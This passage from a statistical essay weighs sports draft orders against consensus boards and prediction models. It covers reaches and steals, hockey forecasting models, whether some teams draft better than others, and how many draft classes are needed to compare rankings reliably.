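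The teams' early lead comes from a small number of players. If the two lists shared 80 percent of their top 18, as they did at most depths, only about 22 players in six drafts were on the teams' list but not the board's. If the players the board had in their place were about as good as the average for its top 18, each of those 22 would have to be worth 2.6 times as much to produce the lead. A few quarterbacks could account for that, because quarterbacks get far more WAR than other players and the board doesn't rank them higher for it. The lead may therefore reflect what the board's contributors were trying to rank more than who judges talent better.

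Over the Cap's comparison for 2015 to 2018 uses average yearly pay on a player's second contract:

| Place on the list | Draft order | Consensus board |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | $16.4 million | $14.6 million |
| 11–20 | $12.4 million | $9.4 million |
| 21–32 | $7.4 million | $11.0 million |
| 33–47 | $8.1 million | $7.9 million |
| 48–63 | $6.1 million | $4.9 million |
| 208–223 | $0.9 million | $2.3 million |

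The pattern resembles PFF's. The teams' first 20 picks earned 20 percent more than the board's top 20, but over all 32 places the lead was only about 1 percent. The two lists had mostly the same first-round talent, and the teams put it in a better order. The board's advantage at the bottom comes partly from Over the Cap leaving out undrafted players, which removes many of the board's worst late choices but keeps the teams' worst late picks.

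A consensus board combines many opinions, but they are far from independent. In the 2026 essay *The Consensus Draft Board Debate is Sports Culture War at Its Worst*, deBoer points out that the contributors watch the same games and read one another's lists. If the errors of 100 boards have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces error only about as much as averaging two independent boards would, and adding another 100 similar boards would hardly help.

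### Reaches and steals

Fans call a player a reach if a team takes him much earlier than the boards had him, and a steal if he falls much later. Over the Cap grouped players by the size of the gap:

| Gap between pick and board rank | Second contract if taken earlier | Second contract if taken later |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 places | $6.4 million | $5.6 million |
| 25–50 places | $3.4 million | $2.8 million |
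| 50–75 places | $3.5 million | $3.0 million |
| 75–100 places | $2.9 million | $1.8 million |
| 100–200 places | $3.9 million | $0.7 million |

In every row, the players whom teams liked more than the board did went on to earn more than the fallers. The board had rated the fallers higher, which makes the result stronger evidence for the teams. But early picks get more chances to earn a good second contract, so being picked early may itself explain some of the gap.

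Hasan's own figures seem to favour the board. *The consensus board discord* reports that about 75 percent of big reaches in the top 100 picks did worse than their pick number would suggest, compared with about 25 percent of big steals.

Both results can be true, because they use different comparisons. Suppose the best forecast gives two-thirds of the weight to the pick and one-third to the board. If a team takes a player 40th and the board ranks him 80th, he should perform like a 53rd pick. If a team takes a player 80th and the board ranks him 40th, he should perform like a 67th pick. The first player, the reach, has the better career, as Over the Cap found, but does worse than expected of a 40th pick, as Hasan found. A board can therefore be less accurate than the draft order and still contain information that teams have missed. The direct test is to predict careers from both rankings together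 and see whether the board improves on the draft order alone.

PFF's *Investigating the steals and reaches in the 2021 NFL Draft* measures the gap between a player's pick and his board rank in terms of pick value. Clelin Ferrell, who was ranked 22nd and taken fourth, therefore counts as a much bigger reach than a player ranked 150th and taken 132nd. PFF also left out quarterbacks and compared each player with the WAR expected from both his pick and his board rank.

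The average board rank of drafted football players is bound to be later than their average pick, however well the teams choose. Teams always draft some players from far down the board, or from off it altogether, while others ranked above them go undrafted. For the league as a whole, this explains the common complaint that every team reaches more than it steals.

### Statistical models

The most detailed test of a model against the draft order is in hockey. Schulte and colleagues' method sorts prospects into groups using questions such as whether Central Scouting ranked a player better than 12th. It then estimates each player's chance of reaching the NHL from his junior statistics, size, age and scouting rank. They fitted it to three draft classes at a time and tested it on later ones. The rank correlations with games played, corrected for ties, were:

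| Test class | Draft order | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 2002 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 2007 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 2008 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The model won all four times, by 0.18 on average, but no team could have used it at the time. To rank the 2001 class, it learned from the first seven years of players drafted between 1998 and 2000, most of which came after the 2001 draft. A fair test for 2007 would have used only classes whose seven years had ended, such as those of 1998 and 1999.

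The sample also favors the model because it contains only drafted players. In the last row of the earlier table, a list no better than the teams' ranking leads that ranking by 0.14 among drafted players. The size of this effect in hockey is unknown, but it could explain much of the model's lead. Ranking everyone on Central Scouting's lists, and counting the NHL games that undrafted players actually played, would largely settle how much it explains.

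Schulte and colleagues also describe players whom the model rated higher than the scouts did, such as Brad Marchand, a future champion whom Central Scouting ranked 80th. Marchand was drafted in 2006, and the data used to build the groups included his draft class. His success therefore illustrates how the model works but is not evidence that it can forecast.

In a University of Waterloo thesis, Alcox also reports that models using draft-year statistics and scouting reports outperformed the NHL's actual selections. Both hockey models use scouts' opinions, so their success wouldn't mean that teams can do without scouts.

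### Do some teams draft better than others?

Even if teams as a group are hard to beat, one team might be better than the rest. Massey tested this in football by comparing the games each player started in his first five years with the long-run average for his pick. He then checked whether teams that did well in one draft also did well in the next. For the 1991 to 2006 drafts, the correlation was −0.14, which was not statistically significant. He got the same result using Pro Bowls and the dollar value of performance.

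A lasting difference in skill would produce a positive correlation, but measuring players by games started may hide it. A team has a limited number of starting places, so if its 1995 picks fill several of them, its 1996 picks will start less often, even if they are just as good. Playing grades would be less affected, though only for players who get onto the field.

Paine's *No Team Can Beat the NFL Draft* measured draft results with Approximate Value, a rough measure of a football player's contribution. The correlation between a team's results in consecutive drafts was 0.06 for total value and 0.02 for value per pick. For individual general managers it was 0.03. It rose to 0.24 between consecutive three-year spans, but that figure covers only managers who kept their jobs for six years. Ten years later, Paine's *NFL Teams Still Can't Beat the Draft* again found no year-to-year correlation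 for 2014 to 2023, although the latest of those classes had not yet completed the five seasons he uses. Seattle drafted best from 2004 to 2013 but was ordinary in the following decade. The best team in that later decade was Kansas City, which had been no better than mediocre in the earlier one.

In hockey, Schuckers and Argeris compared each team's gain over Central Scouting from 1998 to 2000 with its gain in 2001 and 2002. The correlation was about 0.2 for all three outcomes and was not significant.

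These tests could easily miss real differences. A hockey team makes about seven picks a year, and games played has a standard deviation of 124 from player to player. Luck alone therefore moves a team's average by about 27 games per pick over three drafts and 33 over two. Suppose teams truly differ in skill, with a standard deviation of 10 games per pick, which is nearly as much as the whole estimated benefit of scouting. The expected correlation between the two periods is then

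$$\frac{10^2}{\sqrt{(10^2+27^2)(10^2+33^2)}} \approx 0.10$$

With 30 teams, the standard error of a correlation near zero is 0.19, so the result of 0.2 is compatible with either no difference between teams or a large one.

Longer records would make skill easier to detect. If teams' results in consecutive drafts had a correlation of 0.05 and each team's skill never changed, two separate ten-draft averages would have a correlation of about 0.34. But teams replace their scouts and managers, so a ten-year record often covers several different groups of people. A general manager's reputation for drafting well rests on too few picks to justify much confidence. Even among 32 equally skilled teams, the luckiest will usually finish about two standard deviations above the average.

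The draft order could be improved even if no team drafts better than the others, because all the teams could share the same mistake. An outsider who avoided it would rank prospects better than any team.

### How many drafts are enough?

When two rankings differ by a few hundredths in a single class, luck is usually a sufficient explanation. If a ranking has no real relationship with careers, the standard error of Spearman's rho is about

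$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

which is 0.13 for the 60 players of a basketball draft. A worthless ranking could therefore easily score anywhere from −0.25 to 0.25. For the 20 players a year in *Ranking the Rankers*, the standard error is 0.23, or 0.16 for a writer with two years of boards. The article nevertheless used its results to weight three writers' forecasts for 2022, and gave 40 percent to Hollinger, who had exactly two.

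Suppose one board's true rho is 0.40 and another's is 0.32. Their standard errors in a class of 60 are about 0.115 and 0.122. If an analyst tests the boards on different classes, the errors are independent, and the difference has a standard error of

$$s = \sqrt{0.115^2 + 0.122^2} \approx 0.168$$

This is twice the gap of 0.08. Averaging over *m* classes divides it by the square root of *m*. To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level, the gap must be 2.8 standard errors, so

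$$m = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{0.08}\right)^2 \approx 35$$

Thirty-five basketball classes would take a generation.

Testing both boards on the same classes works much better. If an unexpected injury ruins the career of a player whom both boards ranked third, both scores fall, and the difference between them hardly moves. The more alike the boards are, the more of the luck cancels out:

| Correlation between the two boards | Standard error of the difference, one class | Classes needed |
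|---|---|---|
| Tested on different classes | 0.168 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.080 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.057 | 4 |

The analyst also has to estimate the standard error from these few classes, which raises the number needed from eight to about ten. The table assumes that the better board is better by the same amount every year. If its true advantage varies between classes with a standard deviation of 0.08, the number needed rises from eight to 16. Very similar boards are also less likely to differ by as much as 0.08.

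Football needs fewer classes because each has about 250 players, which cuts the standard error of a correlation near zero to 0.06. For boards with a correlation of 0.8, two classes would be enough if the advantage were constant. About ten would be needed if it varied between years as much as in the basketball example, because having more players per class doesn't reduce that variation.

Because results vary from one draft class to the next, evidence is better counted by class than by player. Players in one class share the same scouts, rumours and surprises. In *Ranking the Rankers*, the draft order predicted careers well in 2016 and 2018 but poorly in the other four years. Classes also differ in talent, so a comparison of total value can depend heavily on one or two strong years. Experts do not always foresee these differences. Paine (2024), in *Do We Know a Weak NBA Draft When We See It?*,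 found that the top prospects of 2015 had the sixth-best grades of the classes he studied but went on to produce the least value.

To allow for this, an analyst can resample whole draft classes. With ten classes, the computer draws ten at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference between the two boards. It repeats this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. Resampling individual players would give too narrow a range, because it would treat 600 basketball careers as 600 separate pieces of evidence.

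Resampling can't make up for having too few draft classes. Schulte and colleagues' model beat the draft order by 0.26, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.07 in four classes. Resampling these differences gives a range of about 0.10 to 0.27 for the average lead. A standard calculation that allows for the small number of classes gives a more realistic range of 0.02 to 0.34. Even that is optimistic, because the first two tests used one fitted model and the last two used another. The analyst in effect has two experiments, with average leads of about 0.27 and 0.10.

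Future drafts may provide less evidence. Eric DeCosta, the Baltimore Ravens' general manager, said in 2026 that over the previous three years or so more teams seemed to be drafting the way his did. He suspected that shared data and statistical models were part of the cause (*NFL Draft consensus boards*, 2026). If public boards also come to agree more with the teams, each draft will contain fewer disagreements to score.

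Old boards are therefore worth keeping. Hasan's boards from 2014 to 2021 already provide eight football classes with complete five-season records. Someone who starts publishing a basketball board in 2027 and wants ten classes with seven seasons each must wait until 2043.
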